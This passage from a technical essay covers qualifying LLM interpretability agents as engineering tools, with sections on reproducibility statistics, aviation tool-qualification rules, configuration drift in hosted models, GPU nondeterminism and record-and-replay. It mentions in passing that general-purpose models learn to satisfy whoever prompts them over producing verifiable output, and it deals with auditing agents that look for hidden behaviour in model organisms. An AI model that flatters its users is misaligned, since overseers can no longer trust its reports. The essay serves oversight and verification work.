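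ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, turns these ideas into numbers. It treats each result as the sum of an overall average m, a shift B that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error e that changes with every measurement:

y = m + B + e

If σ_L is the standard deviation of the shifts between laboratories and σ_r that of the random errors within a laboratory, the reproducibility standard deviation σ_R follows from

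σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Suppose a team scores an agent's findings from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation is 6 points between runs at one laboratory and 8 points between laboratories, then the reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R, is √(36 + 64), or 10 points. With roughly normal errors, 95% of pairs of results from the same laboratory differ by no more than about 2.8 × 6, or 17 points. For pairs from two different laboratories, the limit is about 28 points. A developer that repeats runs only on its own servers would therefore underestimate the differences its customers will see.

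Strict determinism means perfect repeatability, with σ_r equal to zero, but it doesn't guarantee reproducibility. With a pinned seed, an agent might return the same report every time for one prompt and a different report when someone rewords the prompt. Determinism also doesn't make the results right. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, which is how closely results agree with one another, from trueness, which is how close their average is to an accepted reference value. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has high precision but poor trueness.

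### Four demands and two explanations

An agent's operational requirements could specify identical text, an identical verdict, correctness in every variant, or an error rate below a stated limit. Two explanations of the same attention head show how much these criteria differ.

Suppose the agent reports in one run that the head copies the name that occurs only once in the prompt, and in another run that the head copies the name of the person being given something. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both explanations predict that the head copies "Mary". They differ on "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". The first explanation predicts "Michael", but the second makes no prediction because nobody is being given anything.

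| Demand | Condition | Result for the two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every run on a case produces exactly the same report | Fail |
| Identical verdict | Every run on a case leads to the same recorded conclusion | Pass if the conclusion is "copies names"; fail if it is the rule for choosing the name |
| Every variant correct | No report the agent could produce on a case is wrong | Both can be correct for giving sentences; they can't both be correct for sentences in general |
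| Bounded error rate | The probability of a wrong report is below a stated limit | Two reports are too few to tell |

Requiring identical text would rule out a harmless change of wording, such as "the name that is not repeated", and would accept an agent that gave the same wrong explanation every time. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an example of a useless output that a tool could repeat perfectly. A language model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, but the test can never fail because it gets its expected answer by calling the same function. The real advantage of identical text is efficient testing, because one run shows what the tool will always do on that case, provided the configuration doesn't change.

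An identical verdict is closer to what the user needs, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose the verdict is simply "hidden behaviour" or "no hidden behaviour", and each run is independently right with probability p. Two runs then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The probability that two independent runs are both right or both wrong is 82%, whether the agent is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

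The FAA's 2003 interpretation requires every variant to be correct, and it fits the user's purpose best. The two explanations could both meet this standard if the operational requirements cover only sentences about giving, but at least one is wrong if they cover all sentences with two names.

The demand also covers every report the agent could have produced, whether or not anyone has seen it. The diagram tool's output can vary only in the order of its entries, but a language model's output can also vary in content. At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so ordinary sampling could in principle produce any report, including a false one. Operators can exclude unlikely tokens, but this only reduces the number of possible reports and doesn't make the remaining ones correct.

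An agent can meet this demand if a trustworthy checker, such as a proof checker, rejects every wrong output. But the agent may not need qualification in that case, because the user is relying on verified output. The FAA's interpretation is therefore least helpful for a report of no hidden behaviour that nobody can verify, which is where the developer most needs help.

For such reports, the realistic requirement is a bounded error rate. The agent may sometimes be wrong, but the developer has to show how often, for a stated range of cases. DO-178B offers a limited precedent, because it allowed a trial period to show that a tool met its operational requirements. During the trial, engineers verified the tool's output and recorded, analysed and corrected its problems. They could use evidence from experience, but the trial did not set an acceptable rate of uncorrected errors.

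For a safety argument, correctness in every variant is the most valuable of the four kinds of repeatability, followed by a bounded error rate, an identical verdict and, last, identical text. An agent that always produces the same text also always gives the same verdict, and an agent that is correct in every variant has an error rate of zero. But even complete agreement between runs does not establish that the agent is correct.

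### Whether language models can be deterministic enough to qualify

The argument against qualifying language models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers may qualify a tool only if it is deterministic.
2. Language-model tools are not deterministic.
3. Therefore engineers may not qualify them.

The argument is valid as long as "deterministic" means the same thing in both premises. If the word has its strict sense, the first premise has a narrow basis. It matches the text of DO-178B and the FAA's exception for tools that affect the final executable. The FAA rejected it for other tools in 2003, and the car and industrial standards don't contain it. Aviation law also doesn't govern interpretability agents, so an AI developer who borrows these procedures for one can choose a more useful requirement. The second premise describes how people usually run language models, but a team that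 pins the seed and controls the hardware can get much closer to identical output. If the output became fully identical, the argument would no longer apply, but the agent would be no better at finding hidden behaviour.

The argument is much harder to answer if "deterministic" has the FAA's correctness-based sense. The first premise then requires that no possible variant of the output is wrong, which a user would want. The second premise is true of any agent that might report finding nothing when the target model has a hidden behaviour. The problem is then that some possible reports are false and nobody can tell which.

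People can also switch between the two senses without noticing. They may accept that qualification requires only correctness-based determinism, but then cite changes in a language model's wording between runs as evidence that it fails that requirement. Those changes show only that the model lacks strict determinism. An agent that expressed the same correct finding in a hundred different ways would break DO-178B's rule but still satisfy the FAA's interpretation.

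Engineers who doubt that language models can qualify also have concerns that exactly repeatable output would not resolve. Charrier objects to probabilistic results, citing "determinism/predictability", a phrase that combines two requirements Kornecki and colleagues had tried to separate. But Charrier also asks how developers trained the AI, and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain how it reached a decision.

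Seres, of Astra Labs, reached a similar conclusion in a September 2025 talk on DO-178C and the European space software standards known as ECSS. Seres called qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs", but did not give a lack of determinism as the reason. Consistent output was one of four quality goals in the talk, alongside factual accuracy, alignment with the user's intent, and explainability. Seres warned that general-purpose models learn to satisfy the person prompting them, which doesn't always mean producing correct output that someone can verify. Until qualification becomes feasible, Seres wants companies to trace everything an AI tool generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. Both the warning and the advice would still apply if every run produced the same text.

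If the first premise requires only a known and sufficiently low error rate, the second becomes a claim about how a particular agent performs on a particular kind of case. The fact that language models sample their output at random is not enough to establish that claim. Charrier's question about false positives and false negatives is then the right one, and the developer has to answer it with test results.

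## Fixing the version of the tool

Test results apply only to the configuration that was tested. If a developer tests an agent in March and the model's provider changes something in April, the error rate from March may no longer apply, even if the model has the same name. So before any test counts, the developer has to list everything that could affect the agent's findings, and either freeze each item or have a way to detect changes to it.

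Aviation engineers call fixing the version of a tool "configuration management". In a 2003 order, since withdrawn, the FAA expected companies seeking credit for qualifying a tool to keep it under configuration management. It also expected the operational requirements to define the tool's environment, including the operating system and any specialised hardware.

### The configuration list

The list for a simple code checker might contain only a version number, an operating system and a settings file, but the list for an interpretability agent needs at least nine entries.

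| Item | What to record | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A checksum of the files, or the exact model name if hosted | Alter the agent's knowledge and judgement without any error message |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | File version and checksum | Use up the agent's memory faster or slower |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Full text, including descriptions of the tools | Change which hypotheses the agent considers |
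| Scaffold code | Code version, memory rules and stopping rule | End runs early or discard old results |
| Experiment tools | Versions of the scripts and their libraries | Give the agent wrong measurements |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and any limits on unlikely tokens | Change how much findings vary and how often they are wrong |
| Serving software | Program, version and start-up options | Shift the token scores or corrupt the text |
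| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and driver versions | Shift the token scores, because chips can round numbers differently |
| Scoring model | All of the above for the model that judges the findings | Raise or lower the measured success rate of an unchanged agent |

A fault in the experiment tools is particularly hard to spot from the agent's report. Suppose an update to the patching script shifts the layer numbers by one. The agent requests layer 9, gets layer 10, and reasons sensibly from the wrong data to a wrong conclusion. Since the script is ordinary software, the developer can guard against this by testing the script on a component whose effect is already known.

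The tokenizer matters because scaffolds often limit an agent's memory by counting tokens. A forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input. A limit of 100,000 tokens could then hold only as much text as about 74,000 tokens did before, and the agent might lose its earliest experiments from memory even though nobody had changed the scaffold.

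Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a reporting standard that covers much of this list, including the exact prompts, the model identifier, the settings and the version of the tests. It also includes the date and time of each test, because a hosted service can change under the same identifier, but it doesn't specifically list the hardware. Ortin's example compares a hosted Gemini model with a downloaded Qwen model. The record gives the version of the serving program used for Qwen, but it can only identify the Gemini service as the one available on 24 September 2026. Another team could install the same serving program, but couldn't go back to the Gemini service of that date.

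### Downloaded weights and hosted models

A team that downloads a model's weights can fix nearly everything on the list. It can store the files, compare their checksums before each run, save a copy of the serving software and reserve the same machines. It still has to decide what to do when a chip fails or a driver needs a security update, but it knows when these changes happen. However, the team has to pay to run the machines, and many of the strongest models are not available for download.

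With a hosted model, the provider controls the weights, tokenizer, serving software and hardware. If the team also uses a hosted scaffold, the provider controls that too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's public beta of its hosted agent service began shortening long conversations in the background by default on 30 October 2026, while the agent keeps working. Google renamed some of the tools in its hosted Antigravity agent between versions and scheduled the older preview to shut down on 5 October 2026.

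A dated model name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 gives some protection against version changes because it refers to a dated snapshot, while chat-latest refers to whichever model OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. An agent qualified under that name in September would have been using a different model by November.

Even if a name always refers to the same weights, the software around them can change. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images. It did not change the model names, but it advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. An agent that reads plots of attention patterns would have needed new tests, even though the fix was an improvement.

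### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports:

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
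- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, and from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September.
- A compiler bug, also on TPUs, disrupted the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. It affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, shows that one bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, became more widespread on 29 August and lasted until 4 September. This bug and others produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and says it holds them to strict standards of equivalence. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

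An engineer who qualified an agent on Sonnet 4 in July could have used it in late August with the same model name and prompt and gotten less reliable results. An agent also sends several requests in each run. If a run sends five, and each independently has a 16% chance of being affected, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

The engineer could rerun a few known cases before each important use, but this would catch only large faults. If a fault affects 2% of requests, a check of 20 requests has about a 67% chance of missing it. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them in more places. Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, was struck that there appeared to be no unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. An outside team can't make up for missing unit tests because it doesn't have the provider's code.

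### Which settings users can still control

In late 2023, OpenAI gave customers more control over sampling. Its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed for two models, along with a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the state of the provider's systems. If the fingerprint changed, outputs might differ. OpenAI has since archived the guide. Microsoft, which offers both features in its own service, says it makes only a best effort to return the same result for the same seed, and Google says much the same about its seed.

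By late 2026, providers had removed several of these controls from newer models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests that include these settings now fail, and users should guide the model by prompting instead. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the settings, but they have no effect, according to Vincent Schmalbach's blog.

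For qualification, a failed request is better than an ignored setting, because the team learns from the failure that its configuration list is out of date. If the setting is ignored, the list could show a temperature of zero that the model never used. Intermediaries can also ignore settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, ignored a setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began applying the setting. If a team had included the setting all along, its agent could have changed that day without any change to the team's code.

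Seeds may also be unavailable to agents. In the 2025 forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a user explains that OpenAI's seed works only through its Chat Completions interface. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through a different interface, so if seeds are still restricted to Chat Completions, an agent built on it can't set one.

Losing log probabilities makes changes to the model harder to detect. If a provider reports them, a team can send the same text every day and look for small shifts in the figures, which may appear well before the model's wording changes. Without them, the team has to infer a change from the wording, which varies between runs even when the model stays the same. On the other hand, an agent whose user can't set the temperature comes closer to meeting the FAA's 2003 condition that the variation be beyond the user's control.

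### When the provider retires the model

Providers also retire hosted models. The interpretability agent that Haklay and colleagues tested ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired from its own platforms on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in the model's full name. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, which they used as the judge, on 11 December 2026. Unless another platform still offers both models, nobody outside the two companies will then be able to repeat the evaluation with its original agent and judge.

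Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they are based on, so a team that trained its own interpreter on OpenAI's platform would lose it too. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted storage for reusable prompts and its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, so a team that kept its prompts and test results only there could have lost that evidence along with the tool.

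Retired models are one reason researchers struggle to repeat published results. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked usable. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The researchers ran four of these studies 30 times each and the most expensive one 15 times, in some cases repeating only part of the original experiment. Two of the five studies were partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

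The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between languages. The article reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the reruns gave a 95% range of about 46% to 55%. The article didn't state which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Another study proposed a method for improving prompts for summarising code. In the rerun, on what may have been a newer version of GPT-3.5, the method did worse than ordinary prompts on two of the three programming languages. A prompt that improves results on one version of a model may therefore worsen them on another.

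Missing scripts and unstated library versions caused many of the failures, as they do in other software research. Retired models affected five of the 18 studies. OpenAI says it doesn't change a pinned model in ways that affect its output, but the researchers couldn't test this because too few of the studies had pinned one.

### What a change requires

Some of the evidence for a tool may still be valid after the tool changes. Paragraph 9-6g of the FAA's 2003 order called for an impact analysis of every change to a qualified tool. The analysis, which could include a regression analysis, had to be thorough enough to assess the effect on the product and on any other tools the change influenced. IEC 61508 requires engineers to qualify each new version, but lets them rely on evidence from an earlier version if the functional differences do not affect the tool's compatibility with the rest of the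 toolset and the new version is unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults.

When conventional software changes, an engineer compares the old and new code, finds the functions that use the changed lines, and retests them. This also works for an agent's experiment tools and much of its scaffold. An engineer can compare two prompts in the same way, but can't reliably predict how the differences will affect the agent's findings.

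A team that has the weights can also check new serving software or hardware fairly precisely by running the same stored texts through the old and new systems and comparing the scores for every possible next token. The scores should match within a small tolerance, and the comparison involves no sampling. Users of a hosted model can't do this if the provider doesn't return the scores.

New weights are much harder to analyse. Most of the billions of numbers may be different, and nobody can trace a given number to a function such as "recognises a hidden objective". The engineer has to assume any part of the agent's behaviour may have changed. This makes it very hard to argue, as IEC 61508 requires, that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults.

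In place of that analysis, the engineer can run the new version on a regression set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. For an interpretability agent, these could be model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Differences between the old and new results may be due to chance, because the old version's answers also varied between runs. Suppose there are 50 cases and the agent has a 90% chance of success on each. Two runs of the same version will disagree on a given case with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so they will differ on about nine cases. The engineer should therefore run both versions several times on each case, with the same judge, and compare their success rates.

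A regression set can show whether the new version still finds the kinds of behaviour that the old one found, but it can easily miss a new weakness. If the new version fails only on a type of behaviour that makes up 2% of real cases, a set of 50 randomly chosen cases has a 36% chance of including none of that type. A newer model may also have been trained on text about the test cases, as Claude Opus 4.1 had apparently memorised a published circuit. Its score could then rise even if it were no better at investigating unfamiliar models. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some cases unpublished.

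The developer can also prepare for some changes in advance, though not for a change to weights that don't exist yet. In its chapter on older airborne software, the FAA's order suggests that a change to a gain setting might count as minor if the new value is within a range that engineers have already tested and approved. By analogy, a developer could qualify an agent at several levels of reasoning effort and on two types of chip, and then switch between them with little new evidence.

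### When the target models move on

Freezing the agent keeps the evidence about it valid, but the models it has to explain continue to change. A new target model may fall outside the agent's operational requirements even if the agent has not changed. The new model may also be harder to investigate. If it writes out less of its reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5.2 can, an agent that relies on reading transcripts has less information to work with. The developer can keep a qualified agent that gradually becomes less able to explain new models, or switch to a more capable one that has not yet been qualified.

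One response is to archive the old agent so that the developer can at least repeat and check the agent's earlier findings. A company that uses its own model to examine its other models can do this because it has the weights. An outside evaluator who rents the model usually can't, although outsiders are best placed to give an independent judgement. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but until then customers can't run them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. An evaluator who needs the agent for years would be safer using a model whose weights they have downloaded, even if it is less capable. The archive also needs occasional trial runs. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of 16 research packages no longer met the requirements a year after reviewers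 had certified them as reusable.

A developer can also requalify the agent on a schedule, since waiting for the provider's retirement notice may leave too little time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. If requalification takes four months, the developer would have no qualified agent for the last two. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a developer can plan backwards from that date. The developer should also requalify when a new generation of target models appears, even if no requalification is due.

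The developer can also run the old and new agents in parallel on the same target models for a few months before switching. This costs more and is possible only while both agents are available. Disagreements are more informative than agreement. If the new agent reports a hidden behaviour that the old one missed, and a direct test on the target confirms it, the developer has to reconsider the old agent's clean reports on earlier models.

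## Making a run repeat exactly

An agent can produce different reports on the same case even when the team has frozen every item on its configuration list. Some of the variation comes from random sampling, and the team can remove it by fixing the random seed or turning sampling off. The rest comes from rounding inside the chips, and most methods for removing that variation on a busy server date from 2025 and 2026.

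### Seeds and greedy decoding

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. To sample a token, the software can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose stretch contains the next number in the series. If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a draw of 0.70 picks the second. With a fixed seed, the draw at that step is 0.70 in every run, so the software always picks the second token. Setting the temperature to zero requests greedy decoding, in which the software skips the draw and always picks the highest-scoring token.

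Both methods assume that the scores are the same in every run. If the first token's probability rose from 67% to 71%, the same draw of 0.70 would pick the first token instead. Each request also needs its own seeded series of random numbers. A server works on many requests at once, and if they share one series, another user's request can take the number that the agent's request would have received. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system that gives each request its own series.

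### Why the scores change

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On paper, both of these sums equal 1, but a computer gets different answers:

(10^20 − 10^20) + 1 = 1

10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the computer first adds 1 to −10^20. The exact answer has 20 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the 1 disappears.

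Language models often run in a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

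Each token score depends on many sums, which a graphics chip (GPU) splits among its processors. Zhao and colleagues show how the split can change, using the sum a + b + c + d on a chip with two processors. If the server is handling only this request, each processor adds two of the numbers and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, the chip can keep both processors busy by giving each whole sums, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The rounding can therefore differ even though the request is the same.

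Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel threads within the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this common explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that produce a token rarely involve a race between threads. The main cause is the changing size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control.

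Whether such a server is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input, much as Kornecki and colleagues found with older tools. If the input includes everyone's requests, the server gives the same output for the same input, but a user who knows only their own request can see different outputs when they repeat it.

Thread timing affects results in some set-ups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results once the GPU model, software, number format and division of work between chips were fixed, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that the default attention software on Nvidia's H100 chip could produce different texts even when the server handled one request at a time. A team therefore has to test its own installation before assuming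 that an otherwise idle server will repeat its output.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the most likely token is well ahead of the second. They can change it when the two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another configuration, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each case, and every later token was generated from different preceding text.

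Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, worked out how often this should happen. Let g be the gap between the two highest scores and Δ the amount by which a change of hardware shifts that gap. The token can flip only if the shift is larger than the gap, and only if it goes in the right direction, which it does about half the time. The chance of a flip at one token, and of at least one flip in a text of L tokens, is then

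p = ½ × P(g < |Δ|)

P(texts differ) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

In the tested models, about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, and switching between GPU types in BF16 typically shifted the gap by about 0.06. That makes p roughly 0.3%, so two texts of 1,000 tokens would differ about 95% of the time. The estimate is rough, but an agent that writes several thousand tokens per run is very unlikely to produce the same text on different hardware.

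A change in server load alone can also have a large effect on the output. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

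Two runs of an agent may diverge at a tool call. Qi and colleagues ran 188 requests in which a model had to choose a function to call, and in two of them the call changed when only the other requests in the batch changed. That is about 1%, but an interpretability agent makes a series of such calls, and if one changes, the agent runs a different experiment.

### How far the results moved

Yuan and colleagues measured how GPU setup and batch size affect accuracy as well as wording. They ran four models with seven or eight billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding and 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The worst case was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across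 the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

The competition has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth more than 3 percentage points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of the same model's texts differed between configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. Most of the changes in wording either did not affect the final answer or had effects that cancelled out across the set. That cancelling does not help someone who relies on a single finding.

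With more precise arithmetic, in the 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% of the texts on the larger set differed. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed, so the researchers proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts differed.

LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of the sums. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of flipping falls in proportion to the size of the error, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but never zero. Making the output always repeat requires fixing the order of the sums.

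### Fixing the order of the sums

Thinking Machines Lab made runs repeat exactly by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each type of calculation on the chip. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The new kernels are slower because they can't always divide up a job in the fastest way. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds on the first deterministic version. Better attention code cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

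Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's own deterministic mode. SGLang, a serving program, also accepts a seed with each request, so that sampling at temperatures above zero repeats exactly. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

On a shared server, one user's request for deterministic output can slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single such request forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, checks it with a deterministic calculation and goes back to correct any token that differs. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking by concentrating on near-ties. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the deterministic text of two models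 while checking only 15% to 19% of the steps.

Another approach keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of the work they receive. CoRun processes each prompt on its own, then generates the answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. It performs poorly when few requests are active, because most of the chip's work then goes into the padding. A team running one agent on its own server could be in that position. BlockLock, from November 2026, keeps a fixed layout for the requests that need protection and lets the others share the batch. When the other requests changed, about 53% of pairs of runs produced the same text with ordinary batching, compared with all of them with BlockLock. BlockLock took about 5% to 7% longer than ordinary serving in the widely used program vLLM.

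These guarantees hold only for one kind of installation. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changes the order of the additions again, because the GPUs have to combine their partial sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) avoids this by arranging the additions in a tree that is the same for any such split.

Repeating a run exactly on another type of chip is harder, because different generations of GPU use different internal arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues compared three Nvidia generations. In ordinary BF16, the greedy text differed between at least two generations on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. Their system, ReproFuse, uses only arithmetic steps whose results an international standard fully specifies, in an order that depends only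 on the size of the calculation. Across 12 combinations of model and test, one problem still produced different texts, because ReproFuse doesn't cover the attention calculations.

A deterministic mode can also miss a source of variation that its designers did not test. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the token scores from the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang when the same text reached the model by different routes. One comparison matters particularly for agents, which resend a growing history in every round. The server may reuse its saved calculations for the earlier part or, if it has deleted them, redo them. With a Llama model, most of the modes matched in every comparison. With a small Gemma model, no mode did, and scores from reused calculations matched fresh ones in only 9 to 13 of 14 cases. The comparisons checked every bit, so many of the mismatches might never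 change a word.

Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that such routes don't affect the scores. The proof assumes that some things work correctly, including the compiler and the chip. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

| Method | What it does | Reported cost | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Shrinks rounding errors | 34% less memory than FP32, but still slower than BF16 | A few texts still differ |
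| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab, LMSYS) | Fix the order of sums for every batch size | About 34% to 62% more time | Same hardware and software |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Fixes the size of the batch | Faster than batch-invariant kernels if the server is busy | Same hardware, software and number of chips |
| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | Fixes the layout that a protected request sees | About 5% to 7% more time in vLLM | Same installation and batch size |
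| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Fixes the order of most sums across GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention calculations |
| Vosti (Qin and colleagues) | Fixes the kernels and checks reused calculations, with a proof | Slower than ordinary serving | Same hardware, compiler and number format |

A team that runs downloaded weights can therefore make its language model's runs repeat exactly with tolerable overhead, as long as it keeps using the same type of machine. If the team rents its model instead, it can't install these methods, and the provider may not even offer a seed.

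### What a seed does not reach in an agent

Identical scores and a pinned seed guarantee the same text only if the model receives the same input, and much of an agent's input comes from outside the model. Suppose the scaffold stops any experiment that takes more than 60 seconds. An experiment that finishes in 58 seconds on a quiet machine may take 61 on a busy one, and the agent then receives an error message instead of a result. A web search can return different pages on different days. If the agent starts three experiments at once and the scaffold passes on each result as it arrives, the order of the results can change between runs.

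If the agent asks the target model questions, the answers can also vary between runs, because they depend on the target's sampling and on how its server batches the questions. Exact repetition therefore requires a seed and a deterministic server for the target as well.

Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for one Llama model inserts the current date, so the same test can produce a different prompt on a different day. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the problems gave different texts on different GPUs, although the texts would have matched if the date had stayed the same. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

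The scaffold's designers can remove some of these causes. They can limit experiments by steps instead of seconds, sort parallel results by the order in which the agent requested them, and supply a fixed date. They can't make a website return the same page next month, so they need a recording of it.

### Record and replay

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes how to record and replay runs of agents that use tools. During the original run, a recorder stores the configuration, the final answer, and each tool call with its inputs, its result or error, and any retries. In a controlled replay, the model runs again, but the scaffold answers its tool calls from the recording. In a live rerun, the tools run again too. A difference in a controlled replay comes from the agent or its software, while a difference in a live rerun may also come from changed data.

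A recording contains results only for the calls that the agent made the first time. If the agent requests a different experiment during the replay, returning a stored result from another call would be worse than returning nothing, so the scaffold needs a rule for this case. For example, it could stop and report the mismatch, or run the new experiment and mark the result as new.

The engineer also has to decide what should match between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, with synthetic data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. For a record with a negative price, the model decided to quarantine it in all three runs but called a tool to alert a human in only one. An interpretability agent could likewise give the same clean report in two runs but skip an important experiment in one of them.

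Recordings can contain errors that nobody notices until they need the recordings. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests hadn't set the temperature. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default without marking it as one in the logs. For cases where the decision changed between runs, it also rewrote the logs without the tool results, which an investigator would most want to see. A team should try a few replays before it relies on its recordings.

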